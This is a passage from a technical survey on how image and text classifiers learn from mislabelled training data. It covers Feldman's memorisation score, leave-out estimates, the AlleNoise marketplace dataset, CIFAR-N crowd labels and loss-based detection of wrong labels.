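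Another test checked whether the model stored memorised answers like entries in a look-up table, each retrieved only by an exact match with the whole question. If so, disabling any component that read part of the question should have destroyed the memorised answer. Disabling important components usually weakened the answers only moderately, which suggests that the model had spread each one over several parts of the input.

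In the addition model, the researchers traced the override to small changes in individual units. One sum was mislabelled as 3536 + 4028 = 6108, when the correct answer is 7564. Before the model memorised the wrong answer, one unit responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, including this one. Afterwards it responded similarly to most sums, but its activation for this one had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the earlier activations in the higher layers, the model largely lost its memorised answers and its accuracy on new sums returned to 100%.

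In this model, memorising added local exceptions to a general rule and left the rule intact. The models were small and the noise rate was low, and the researchers expect the general rule to break down as the rate rises. At 80% noise, Liu and Lu could still extract the correct rule for modular addition from a network that gave poor answers, but the rule was spread across many units and mixed with the memorised labels.

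### Wrong examples among correct neighbours

Wider networks often handle label noise better once they are well past the size needed to fit every label. As width increases, the error on new data typically falls, rises near the point where the network can just fit the training set, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (Gu, Zheng and Aste, 2023) proposes that the second fall happens because wide networks isolate the mislabelled examples.

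To test this, they used the activations of the last layer before the output to find the correctly labelled images most similar to each mislabelled training image. They then checked whether most of these belonged to the mislabelled image's true class. If so, a new image of the same kind should have many correctly labelled examples close to it, and the single mislabelled one should have little effect.

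On 4,000 MNIST digits with 10% or 20% noise, around 70% of mislabelled images had such neighbours in networks near the fitting point. In wider networks, the share rose to nearly 100% and test accuracy rose to 85%. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the share reached about 60%, dipped near the fitting point and returned to about 60% at greater widths. The share and test accuracy rose and fell together, but this does not establish that isolation caused the improvement in accuracy.

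In ResNet-18, by contrast, the share fell to zero once the network was wide enough to fit the labels, and stayed there, because the neighbours of each mislabelled image belonged to the class it was wrongly labelled as. Test accuracy still improved again with width, so isolation in the last layer is not necessary for the second fall in test error. However, the wide convolutional networks beat the wide ResNets by about five points on noisy data, as the researchers' explanation predicts.

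### Traces of human errors

Most of these experiments used random label errors, so an inner layer that followed the general rule in the data would point to the true class. When the errors depend on the input, the network may learn them as part of the rule, and its inner layers then may not encode the true class.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image networks on several noisy datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with crowd labels, which contain human errors. They trained until the networks had fitted nearly all the wrong labels. Apart from the class on its label, the closest class to a mislabelled image in the last layer was its true class in at most 8% of cases. This agrees with the ResNet-18 result.

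The researchers then examined each image's gradient. Its size shrinks as the network fits the label, because it contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the label. Dividing the gradient by its total size cancels this factor:

pattern = |gradient| / (sum of |gradient| over all the weights examined)

The remaining pattern shows which weights the image would change most. The researchers compared each image's pattern, taken from the last four blocks of layers, with the average pattern for each class. Across 19 settings, the closest class other than the one on the label was now the true class for 39% to 93% of mislabelled images (median 73%). A cat image labelled "dog" still produces catlike activations in the earlier blocks, which training alters less than the last layer.

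The trace was weaker when people had confused similar classes. The researchers flagged an image if its pattern inside the network fitted another label better than the given one. On CIFAR-100, this caught 54% of the human errors that put an image in the wrong broad group of classes, but only 28% of those that confused two classes in the same group.

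## Retraining without an example: wrong labels learned without memorising

Probing a network or studying its gradient patterns after it has trained on a wrong label cannot show what it would have predicted without that example. Researchers find this out by retraining the network with the example left out.

### Feldman's memorisation score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this comparison into a definition:

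memorisation score = P(output is the given label, example in the training set) − P(output is the given label, example left out)

The first term is the inclusion probability and the second is the exclusion probability. They are probabilities because each training run uses random starting weights and a random order of examples. If 98 of 100 networks trained with a listing predict its given label, and 6 of 100 trained without it do so, the score is 0.92. Feldman treats a label as memorised when its score is above a fixed value, such as 0.5.

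The average inclusion probability over all the mislabelled training examples is M, the memorised fraction. The average exclusion probability is what Q, the repetition rate, would be if each of these examples were held out in turn. Their average score is therefore M − Q.

### Thousands of networks instead of millions

Computing the score directly means retraining many times for every single example. With 50,000 examples, even a rough estimate, with a standard error of 0.1, would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, cut this to a few thousand:

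1. Draw a random 70% of the training examples and train a network on them. Repeat this thousands of times.
2. For each example, take the networks that trained on it and count how often they output its given label.
3. Do the same for the networks that trained without it, and subtract.

Using every network to score every example reduces the number of networks needed. "What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100, so each image was in the training set of about 2,800 and missing from about 1,200. That keeps the standard error of a score below 0.02.

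The estimate comes from networks trained on 70% of the data, which are less accurate than a network trained on all of it (72.3% against 75.9% on CIFAR-100 test images). Exclusion probabilities are therefore probably a little too low for labels that a network can infer from similar examples.

Duplicates are a problem here too, as they are in random splits, because the network may have memorised the wrong label from a copy left in the training set. This is a risk with image collections. When Feldman and Zhang looked for training images that strongly affected the prediction for a particular test image, the strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

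### When fitting rare examples is necessary

Feldman introduced the score as part of an argument that good accuracy can require memorising. He models each class as a mixture of groups, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. A network cannot classify a group reliably until it has seen at least one member, and many groups in a long-tailed dataset appear exactly once.

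Whether fitting that lone example helps depends on how rare its group is. If the group makes up about one in n of all inputs, where n is the size of the training set, new members will appear often enough for fitting it to help. If the group is far rarer, fitting the example is almost useless. A single example is not enough to tell which kind of group it came from, so the best strategy is to fit every such example.

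A learner that does not fit examples from rare groups can have a much higher error. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their group. With ten classes, a learner that does not fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner, whose error is about 15%.

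Feldman and Zhang found the predicted effect in real data. On CIFAR-100 they identified 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image markedly improved accuracy on one test image of the same class. When they retrained without the training images from these pairs, accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%.

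The argument also explains why a good learner fits some wrong labels, although fitting them doesn't itself help. Suppose 100 training examples are each the only one from their group, and 10 have wrong labels. A learner that fits all 100 will classify 90 groups correctly. A learner that fits none and guesses among ten classes will classify about 10 correctly. The gain comes entirely from the 90 correct labels, and a learner that could identify the 10 wrong ones would do better by ignoring them. Feldman's theorem for noisy data therefore assumes that a lone example's given label is more likely to be true than any other label.

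When a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, the network can infer the true label from them. A dome lamp listed as a pendant would usually have such neighbours. Feldman says that memorising the wrong label in these cases is unnecessary and "can even be harmful".

An experiment in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) separates the two kinds of memorised example, mislabelled images and rare images with correct labels. They ranked the training images of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, by how well networks could predict each label without training on the image. When they removed the lowest-ranked images and retrained, accuracy at first improved, because most of those images were mislabelled. It fell once they had removed about 10,000 images, because they were then discarding rare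 images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer label errors, removing the lowest-ranked images was no better than removing images at random.

### Two causes of a low score

A score close to zero means only that the two probabilities are close. The table gives invented figures for three mislabelled listings.

| Listing and its wrong label | Inclusion probability | Exclusion probability | Score |
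|---|---|---|---|
| Dome lamp listed as a pendant lamp, a mistake many sellers make | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Dome lamp listed as a desk lamp, one seller's slip | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| Electric toothbrush listed as a winter tyre | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The desk lamp is the standard case of memorising, because the network outputs the wrong label only if it trained on that label. The pendant lamp and the toothbrush have almost the same low score, but for different reasons. The network calls the dome a pendant whether or not that listing was in the training set, because it learned to do so from other listings. It calls the toothbrush a toothbrush in either case, because it never fitted the wrong label.

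The exclusion probability on its own distinguishes these two. It is the chance that the network makes the labeller's mistake on an input it has not seen, so it measures repetition for each example, whereas Q gives only the average. In Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment with cats labelled "object", a typical mislabelled cat would probably have an exclusion probability of about 0.3. It could be close to 1 for blurry cats if people always mislabelled them and the network could recognise them.

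A network that interpolates fits every training label, so its inclusion probabilities are all close to 1 and the toothbrush case cannot arise. The score is then about 1 minus the exclusion probability, so a low score on a wrong label always means that networks trained without the example usually repeat the error. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) concludes from this kind of relationship that Feldman's score really measures generalisation, because it depends on whether the network can classify an example after training on the rest of the data.

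*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) studied how to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained network. When the examples had low memorisation scores, the original network already behaved much like one retrained without them, so there was little to remove. Deleting one dome listing from the training set will therefore not stop the network from calling domes pendants. That requires correcting or deleting most of the listings that share the mistake.

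A high exclusion probability needs the same control as a high Q, a comparison with networks trained on true labels.

### Human errors on CIFAR-10

Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, estimated both probabilities for the crowd workers' CIFAR-10 labels collected by Wei and colleagues, using a version with one worker's label per image and about 17% of labels wrong. Earlier tests had shown that networks trained on human errors did up to 6% worse than networks trained on class-conditional errors with the same rates for each pair of classes. Lim and colleagues expected this was because networks learn human errors as patterns, without having to memorise them.

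To save computing time, they estimated scores for only a subset of the data, with equal numbers of wrong and correct labels. They trained 1,500 ResNet-34 networks, each time leaving out a random 30% of this subset, so each example was used to train about 1,050 networks and left out for about 450. They then repeated the procedure with synthetic class-conditional errors.

The histogram of scores seemed to contradict their expectation. Low scores were more common among synthetic errors than human ones, as if networks had to memorise human errors more.

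Plotting the inclusion and exclusion probabilities separately showed that many of the synthetic errors had low scores because both probabilities were low, as with the toothbrush. The networks had never fitted these labels. Noticeably more of the human errors had both probabilities above 0.6, as with the dome listed as a pendant. Synthetic errors were sparse in that region, as one would expect from class-conditional noise.

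Lim and colleagues do not count the human errors above 0.6, so we cannot tell what share of the errors the networks repeated. Their evidence is a scatter plot that is "visibly more dense" in that region, and they chose the threshold to fit the region. They also did not check how networks trained on the true labels would classify the same images.

They then used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, to look for what the repeated errors had in common. CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. On a two-dimensional map of these lists, the repeated errors formed tight clusters inside the region of their true class, most clearly for deer and cats. The wrong label tended to be that of the nearest other class. In one cluster of deer, it was often "horse". Some of these deer look like moose, which have no class of their own in CIFAR-10,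 so their true label is debatable. Two-dimensional maps can make clusters look tighter than they are.

### Errors in clusters

Lim and colleagues used this observation to generate errors, which they call cluster-based noise. They pick random points within each class on the CLIP map and relabel every image within a certain radius of a point as the nearest other class. They adjust the radius and the number of points to reach the desired noise rate.

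They compared it with an existing type of instance-dependent noise that mislabels images near a trained network's boundary between two classes. Test accuracy with ordinary training was lower for cluster-based noise in every setting:

| Dataset and noise rate | Errors near the boundary | Errors in clusters |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 35% | 84.4% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 70% | 46.6% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 35% | 63.4% | 46.2% |
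| CIFAR-100, 70% | 47.1% | 17.5% |

A network that repeated every clustered error and made no other mistakes would score 65% at a noise rate of 35%, provided the clusters contained the same share of the test images. The actual network scored 75.4% on CIFAR-10, so it repeated at most about 70% of the errors. At a noise rate of 70%, repeating every error would give 30%, close to the measured 27.2%.

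Methods designed for noisy labels did not solve the problem. The best existing method tested scored 97.1% on CIFAR-10 with 35% boundary errors, but 91.7% with 35% clustered errors. At 70% errors, it scored 47.2% when they were boundary errors and 18.6%, worse than ordinary training, when they were clustered. Many such methods rely on early learning, which fails when nearly all the images in a neighbourhood have the same wrong label.

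Their own remedy mixes each given label with the labels of the image's 100 nearest neighbours in CLIP feature space. A neighbourhood this large is meant to extend beyond the mislabelled cluster and include some correct labels. At 35% noise, the remedy raised accuracy from 91.7% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.3% to 58.8% on CIFAR-100.

These experiments show that clustered errors are harmful, but not that such errors resemble human ones. The noise rates were two to four times the rate in the crowd labels, and relabelling every image within a radius produces cruder errors than human annotators make.

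### Cheaper substitutes for the score

Even with subsampling, the score takes a long time to compute. Figures in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (Zhao and Triantafillou, 2024) imply more than 200 days of computing time for CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. Researchers have therefore looked for quantities they can record during a single training run.

One is loss curvature, which Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) proposed in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*. It measures how abruptly the loss changes around a training image. A network that has memorised one image as an exception often gives a different answer for slightly altered versions of it, so the loss around it is sharply curved. To estimate this, they shift every pixel value up or down at random by a tiny amount h and compare the gradients:

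curvature = average of ‖g(x + hv) − g(x)‖²

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, v is a random list of +1s and −1s, and the average covers ten such lists at each epoch.

They reported a cosine similarity with Feldman and Zhang's scores of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These numbers look stronger than they are. Cosine similarity is high for any two lists of positive numbers, and two unrelated lists drawn evenly between 0 and 1 would reach 0.75. Rank correlation, which is zero for unrelated lists, is a better test. Zhao and Triantafillou used it to compare curvature with several alternatives:

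| Substitute | Rank correlation with the score, CIFAR-10 | Rank correlation with the score, CIFAR-100 | Extra computing time, as a share of one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in the given label | −0.80 | −0.91 | 17% and 8% |
| Share of epochs in which the output matches the label | −0.71 | −0.89 | 17% and 7% |
| Change in output after further training on test data | 0.67 | 0.62 | 16% and 3% |
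| Loss curvature | 0.69 | 0.70 | 197% and 243% |

The first two correlations are negative because networks learn easily predicted labels early and don't need to memorise them. Average confidence was more accurate than curvature and took much less computation. *Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar measure, the average loss over training, which adds almost no computation because training computes the loss anyway.

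### Recovering the exclusion probability

Because these are substitutes for the score, a low value does not necessarily separate the dome from the toothbrush. Average confidence might, since a network should be confident in "pendant lamp" from early on and never confident in "winter tyre". Jiang and colleagues provide some support for this. On CIFAR-10, average confidence had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with their consistency score, which is the exclusion probability averaged over training sets of different sizes.

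But nearly all the labels in that comparison were correct, so the correlation could be just as high if confidence ranked the few wrong ones badly. The tests that did include wrong labels used random ones. Jiang and colleagues gave 25% of CIFAR-10 images random labels, and two measures of learning speed, one of them average confidence, identified over 95% of those images. Garg and colleagues found that curvature also separated injected errors from correct labels well, though less so on CIFAR-100. Random errors have low exclusion probabilities, so neither test shows how a substitute behaves on errors that the network would repeat. Those errors probably have high confidence and low curvature, as correct labels do, and only someone who knows the true labels could tell them apart.

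Another shortcut shows why the example must be left out of all of training. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except the last layer, and then retrained only that layer on random subsets. This was 720 times faster per network, but it found only 38 images with a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. The frozen layers had already learned from the labels of the images left out of the retraining, so the exclusion probabilities were far too high.

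Cross-validation takes less compute and still leaves each example out of training. It splits the training set into five parts and trains five networks, each without one part, so every example gets one prediction from a network that was not trained on it. A single prediction is too crude to estimate one example's exclusion probability, but the average over thousands of mislabelled examples estimates Q well. Repeating the procedure with new random splits gradually shows which individual errors the network repeats.

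## Human labelling errors: the AlleNoise study and similar datasets

AlleNoise, the source of the lamp and toothbrush examples, includes corrected labels for tens of thousands of products that sellers mislabelled, so researchers can measure directly how often a network repeats human errors.

### The marketplace data

Rączkowska and colleagues at Allegro, a Polish online marketplace, collected 502,310 product titles from January 2022 in 5,692 categories. Sellers had put 74,094 of the products, about 15%, in the wrong category, for example by listing a face serum among the face masks. The researchers learned of these mistakes from customers' complaints and from clean-ups in which Allegro's specialists moved products by hand. The dataset gives both the seller's category and the corrected one.

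The other 428,216 products come from the most popular listings in the same categories. The researchers assumed their labels were correct because Allegro's specialists look after high-traffic listings. The titles have a median length of seven words and were machine-translated from Polish into English. Translation made the task harder but barely changed the effect of the sellers' errors, which lowered accuracy by 11.4 percentage points in Polish and 11.1 in English.

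For comparison, the researchers also injected errors into the corrected labels at the same 15% rate. They used symmetric noise, pair-flip noise and two rules that produce more plausible mistakes:

- Nested-flip noise moves products only between neighbours in the category tree, so summer tyres become winter tyres, winter tyres become all-season tyres, and all-season tyres become summer tyres.
- Matrix-flip noise copies the confusions of a trained classifier, so it moves products between categories that a network easily mixes up.

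The classifier was XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on text in many languages, with one output layer added. The researchers trained it for ten epochs and scored the final version. They ran each experiment five times, using a different fifth of the data as the clean test set every time, and averaged the results.

### Sellers' errors against injected errors

The table shows the results of ordinary training, including the repetition rate, Q, on the validation products.

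| Training labels | Clean test accuracy | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 74.85% | not reported |
| Symmetric noise | 71.97% | near zero |
| Pair-flip noise | 71.92% | near zero |
| Nested-flip noise | 71.77% | 2–8% |
| Matrix-flip noise | 70.75% | 2–8% |
| Sellers' labels | 63.71% | up to 70% |

The injected errors lowered accuracy by between 2.9 and 4.1 points, and the sellers' errors lowered it by 11.1 points. Q rose throughout training on the sellers' labels with every training method the researchers used.

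They tested nine methods designed for noisy labels. The table compares six of them with ordinary training.

| Method | Symmetric noise | Pair-flip noise | Sellers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.97% | 71.92% | 63.71% |
| Clipped loss | 73.01% | 71.86% | 63.73% |
| Early-learning regularisation | 72.15% | 73.21% | 63.72% |
| Generalised Jensen–Shannon loss | 73.28% | 71.67% | 63.63% |
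| Provably robust learning | 71.82% | 71.95% | 61.66% |
| Co-teaching+ | 69.38% | 69.80% | 61.06% |
| Self-paced learning | 72.56% | 68.29% | 59.10% |

Several methods helped against injected errors, but none helped against the sellers' errors. The best result on the sellers' labels beat ordinary training by 0.02 points, less than the 0.1 to 0.2 points by which results typically varied between the five runs. Early-learning regularisation, which keeps a network's predictions close to its early ones, gained 1.3 points under pair-flip noise but 0.01 on the sellers' labels.

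The last three methods in the table did repeat fewer of the sellers' errors. They leave out training examples that look suspicious, for instance because their loss is high. These methods classified more of the mislabelled validation products correctly but fewer of the correctly labelled ones, which are 85% of the total, so their overall accuracy fell.

The researchers' tuning may have contributed to the methods' poor results. They chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on correctly labelled validation products, which does not measure whether a method overcomes wrong labels. Some of the chosen settings differ little from ordinary training. Co-teaching, in which two networks select examples for each other, began only at the eighth of the ten epochs. The clipped loss had a limit of 9.5, which is higher than the loss of about 8.6 for a network that guesses at random among 5,692 categories.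 Stronger settings might have reduced repetition further, while lowering accuracy by an unknown amount.

### Specialised and archetypal categories

Sellers' mistakes are concentrated in certain parts of the catalogue. Fashion has 66,839 products and 1,734 errors, while Business and Services has 23,089 products and 11,934 errors. About 56% of all products are in categories where fewer than 5% of the labels are wrong, and 11% are in categories where more than 40% are wrong.

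Rączkowska and colleagues describe two kinds of badly affected category. The first is a specialised category whose products sellers often list under a more general one. For example, they put safety shoes under derby shoes, ankle boots or "other", so a network sees few safety shoes with the right label and many with a wrong one. The second is an archetypal category, the best-known member of a group, where sellers also list products that belong in neighbouring categories. For example, they list many all-season tyres as summer tyres, so the network learns too broad an idea of summer tyres.

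The network was much less accurate on heavily mislabelled categories than on others, and its accuracy on specialised categories fell as their noise rate rose. A shortage of examples does not seem to be the reason, since the correlation between category size and accuracy was only 0.12. The researchers present this mechanism as a hypothesis. Specialised categories may also be hard for a network trained on correct labels, because a seven-word title may not mention that a shoe has a steel toecap. Comparing the two networks' accuracy in each category would test this.

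The mechanism could also explain why leaving out suspicious examples did not help. If most safety shoes have a wrong label, the few with the right label will have the highest loss, and a filter will discard them. The researchers instead suggest that filtering did not help because it removed examples that small categories needed.

### How much of the 70% comes from the wrong labels

Neither the paper nor its appendices give Q for a network trained on the corrected labels, but the published accuracies allow a rough estimate of how much of the 70% comes from the wrong labels.

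Training on the sellers' labels lowered clean accuracy by 11.1 points. If accuracy on correctly labelled products fell by 3 points, about as much as symmetric noise lowered accuracy overall, that would account for about 2.6 of the 11.1 points. The other 8.6 would have to come from the 15% of products that were mislabelled, so accuracy on these would have fallen by about 57 points. A network trained on the corrected labels would then classify at least 57% of them correctly and could repeat the seller's mistake on at most 43%. At least 27 of the 70 points would therefore be due to the wrong training labels.

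The result depends on the assumption that accuracy on correctly labelled products fell by 3 points. If it fell by 8 points or more, the published figures would be compatible with the training labels having no effect on Q. Such a large fall is possible, because a network that learns to label safety shoes as derby shoes also gets the correctly listed safety shoes wrong.

The mislabelled products come from complaints and clean-ups, while the correctly labelled ones are bestsellers. If popular products have a different style of title, a network could use the style to recognise products that are likely to be mislabelled, which would make Q higher than on a random sample of the marketplace. The researchers deleted duplicate titles, but one seller's near-identical listings may remain in both the training and validation sets.

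The 15% noise rate also depends on the sampling. The paper's discussion of limitations explains that the researchers sampled the catalogue to keep the rate near 15%, although the paper says elsewhere that the rate reflects the platform. *Adjudicator* (2025), which used 1,000 of the products to test a label-correction system, describes the AlleNoise categories as tidier than typical industrial records.

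Sellers' mistakes also differ from the injected errors in two ways at once. They depend on the product, and they are concentrated in certain categories, whereas the injected errors affected about 15% of the products in each category they touched. Concentration alone can make a network repeat errors. In *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) mislabelled 57.5% of the items in one dataset. When they gave every mislabelled item the label of the next class, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 12.0%, because most items of each class had the same wrong label. When they spread the wrong labels evenly over all the classes, accuracy fell only to 47.9%.

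In the marketplace data, the categories with noise rates above 40% contain between 30% and 75% of all the errors. A network that learned only the most common label for each category could therefore repeat a large share of the sellers' mistakes without distinguishing between products in the same category. It could reach a Q of 70% only if nearly every product in those categories were mislabelled, so the trained network probably also learned finer patterns. A direct test would inject errors according to the sellers' table of confusions but choose the affected products at random. If Q stayed near 70%, the concentration of errors would explain the result.

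### The puzzle of pair-flip noise

The near-zero Q for pair-flip noise is also hard to explain. In a further experiment, 40% pair-flip noise reduced clean accuracy to 55.18%, compared with 67.29% under 40% symmetric noise, yet Rączkowska and colleagues describe Q as "very low" for both.

Under pair-flip noise, the mislabelled validation products are a random sample of all products, so Q should equal the share of all products that the network puts in the next category. If such mistakes accounted for the whole 19.7-point fall in accuracy, Q would be about 20%. A value near zero would mean that training on labels shifted to the next category made the network put products in other categories instead. Early-learning regularisation restored accuracy to 66.12%, which suggests that ordinary training had begun to fit the wrong labels. The wording may explain part of the puzzle, since 10% or 20% could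 look very low beside 70%.

A near-zero Q also fits badly with Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture that a network which fits all its labels reproduces their distribution on new data. The conjecture allows the two distributions to differ by about 0.25, the network's error after training on correct labels. If none of the network's mistakes matched the noise, the difference at 15% noise would be 0.28, its error rate on the test set, so the conflict is mild. At 40% noise the difference would be 0.45, well outside the allowed range.

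Three features of the experiment could account for the low Q, and the study tests none of them:

- Ten epochs may be too few to fit the injected errors. The researchers do not report M, the memorised fraction, but they do report that the sellers' labels were easier to fit than the injected ones.
- With 5,692 categories, the average category has only about 64 training products. The network may not learn many of them well enough to reproduce the noise, and its mistakes may go to larger categories.
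- Pretraining gives the network useful features from the start, which may delay memorising.

Pretraining alone does not prevent memorising. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image networks for 40 epochs, the networks fitted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels. But after two epochs, the networks had fitted few of them, even when about 58% of the labels were wrong. The low Q could therefore be the combined result of pretraining and short training. Training the marketplace classifier until it fits every label, and recording both M and Q, would test this.

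### Crowd labels on CIFAR

Wei and colleagues ran the experiment that is missing for the marketplace data, using CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, the crowd workers' labels for the CIFAR training images. They tabulated how often workers confused each pair of classes. They then injected errors into the true labels at the same rates, choosing the images at random, and trained a ResNet-34 on each version. The "worst" set in the table has a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one.

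| Label set | Noise rate | Test accuracy, injected errors | Test accuracy, human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9.0% | 92.1% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17.2% | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.2% | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 56.7% | 55.5% |

With true labels, the network reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, human errors lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 points more than random errors with the same confusions between classes, so it matters which images the workers got wrong. On CIFAR-100, the difference was only 1.2 points. The researchers also divided each class into five groups of similar images and found that the errors differed between groups far more than would be expected by chance, which confirmed that the errors depend on the image.

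Lower accuracy is only indirect evidence that networks repeat the workers' errors, because the networks may have become worse in general. The standard CIFAR-N test set cannot distinguish these explanations, because workers relabelled only the training images. Computing Q would require holding out some of the training images and using their human labels. CIFAR-10H, a separate dataset with about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, could also be used, although its labels were collected differently.

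Wei and colleagues did measure memorisation, counting a training image as memorised if the network gave any class a probability above 0.95. They found that networks memorised wrong predictions more readily with human errors than with injected ones. The measure does not require the predicted class to match the image's wrong label, and it covers only training images, so it corresponds to neither M nor Q.

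The three workers' labels put a limit on repetition. Even a network that gave every unseen image its majority label would repeat at most 52% (9.0/17.2) of one worker's errors. The other two workers did not share the remaining errors. Carelessness probably explains some of these, since the noise rate varied from 13% to 24% between ten batches of randomly assigned images. This limit cannot be calculated for the marketplace data, in which each product has only one seller.

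Networks can also ignore most of the crowd workers' errors early in training. After two epochs, the pretrained network of Li and colleagues disagreed with 39.5% of the labels in a sample of the worst set, where 39.4% of the labels were wrong. Unless it also misclassified many correctly labelled images, it had reproduced hardly any of the errors. Methods that rely on early predictions should therefore work on CIFAR-10N. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, one such method, an extended form of early-learning regularisation, raised accuracy on the worst set from 77.7% to 91.1%. The sellers' errors seem to be of a different kind, which the network learns along with the categories.

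At the end of training, human errors had harmed the pretrained network about as much as symmetric noise. The network scored 98.4% on clean test images after training on true labels, 91.0% after fitting one worker's labels, and 90.6% after fitting labels with 20% symmetric noise, a slightly higher error rate than the worker's. In the marketplace study, by contrast, real errors reduced accuracy almost four times as much as symmetric noise at the same rate.

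An experiment in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) seems to show networks learning the workers' mistakes as a general pattern. An image network trained in the ordinary way fitted 98% of the wrong majority labels and 86% of the wrong labels in the worst set. The researchers then trained on a quarter of the images, picked by a rule that favours those with the largest errors early in training. In the worst set, 92% of the labels picked were wrong, and the network's accuracy on clean test images was 5.4%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers attribute this to the network learning consistent human confusions between classes.

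However, a score below chance does not show that the network repeats the workers' mistakes. When 92% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over nine classes, each wrong class has about 10% of the labels and the true class only 8%. A network would then learn to avoid the true class without consistently confusing it with any other, as Baygorrea and Gomes's network did when every digit was mislabelled. Counting how often the network's mistakes on held-out images matched the workers' mistakes would distinguish the two explanations.

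Some predictions counted as repeated labelling errors would be reasonable answers. Wei and colleagues found CIFAR-100 images of a man holding a flatfish that are officially labelled "flatfish" but that workers often labelled "man". A network that answers "man" for a similar picture would be counted as repeating the workers' error.

### Other recent benchmarks

Errors made by a language model can be as systematic as those of sellers. Kim and colleagues studied networks that classify linked items, such as books or web pages, using both an item's own text and its links. They had GPT-4o mini label the items and, for comparison, injected other kinds of error at the same rate. On a set of history books with 32% of labels wrong, accuracy was 83.2% with the original labels, 82.4% with errors spread evenly across classes, 78.8% with errors that replaced the correct class with the next one, and 66.5%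 with the language model's errors.

The researchers had the language model label one dataset ten times and found that it repeatedly made mistakes on the same items, whereas evenly spread errors fell on different items each time. Its wrong labels also came from a few plausible classes, such as "Middle East" for an introduction to Islam that belonged under "World". Among noise types that depended on the item, accuracy was lower when the errors were concentrated in fewer classes. This resembles the marketplace result, but it is a result about accuracy, and it could again be explained either by errors falling on particular items or by errors being concentrated in a few classes.

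The original labels may also be part of the problem. On a dataset of children's books, GPT-4o mini disagreed with 57.5% of the original labels, and a network trained on them reached only 49.6% accuracy. When the categories are this hard to apply, some of the labels counted as errors may be defensible.

Medical labels often reflect disagreement between doctors. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten methods for handling noisy labels on seven datasets, including eye photographs and chest X-rays. The methods did much worse under high noise rates and under the errors in real clinical labels. The benchmark measures accuracy and, for methods that select trustworthy examples, how clean and complete the selection is. It does not measure whether a model repeats the doctors' mistakes on new patients. One of its injected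 types of error would suit that question, because each wrong label comes from the other classes that a trained network rates as plausible, and another network should learn such errors easily.

Islam and colleagues' benchmark gives more control over the cause of an error. They degrade an image, as with the low-contrast dog, and then have a group of trained classifiers label it. They can also keep only images that every classifier got right beforehand, so any later disagreement must come from the damage. Co-teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for noisy labels, failed on some of these errors but handled a similar rate of errors from unreliable labellers. Because the damage is known, researchers could also apply it to held-out images and compare Q for a network trained on the classifiers' labels with Q for one trained on the true labels.

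## Signals from the training run alone

Most teams that suspect label errors do not know which labels are wrong, but they have a record of training that includes each example's loss, the predictions after each epoch and the gradients. Researchers have tried to use this record to find wrong labels, or to tell when a network is memorising them, without any true labels or held-out data.

### Loss on each example

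An example's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to its label. Suppose that a network trained with 40% symmetric noise on ten classes has learned how the labels of each class are distributed, but nothing about individual examples. It gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and each other class about 0.044. Its loss is then 0.51 on a correct label and 3.11 on a wrong one, so sorting by loss would separate the two groups. At 80% noise, the losses are 1.61 and 2.42, so the gap is smaller. Once the network has memorised the wrong labels, it gives nearly every training label a probability close to 1, and both losses approach zero.

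The usual score for such a separation is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Baygorrea and Gomes averaged each training digit's loss over the first 10, 25 or 50 epochs and computed the AUROC under symmetric noise:

| Noise rate | First 10 epochs | First 25 epochs | First 50 epochs |
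|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 40% | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| 60% | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.934 |
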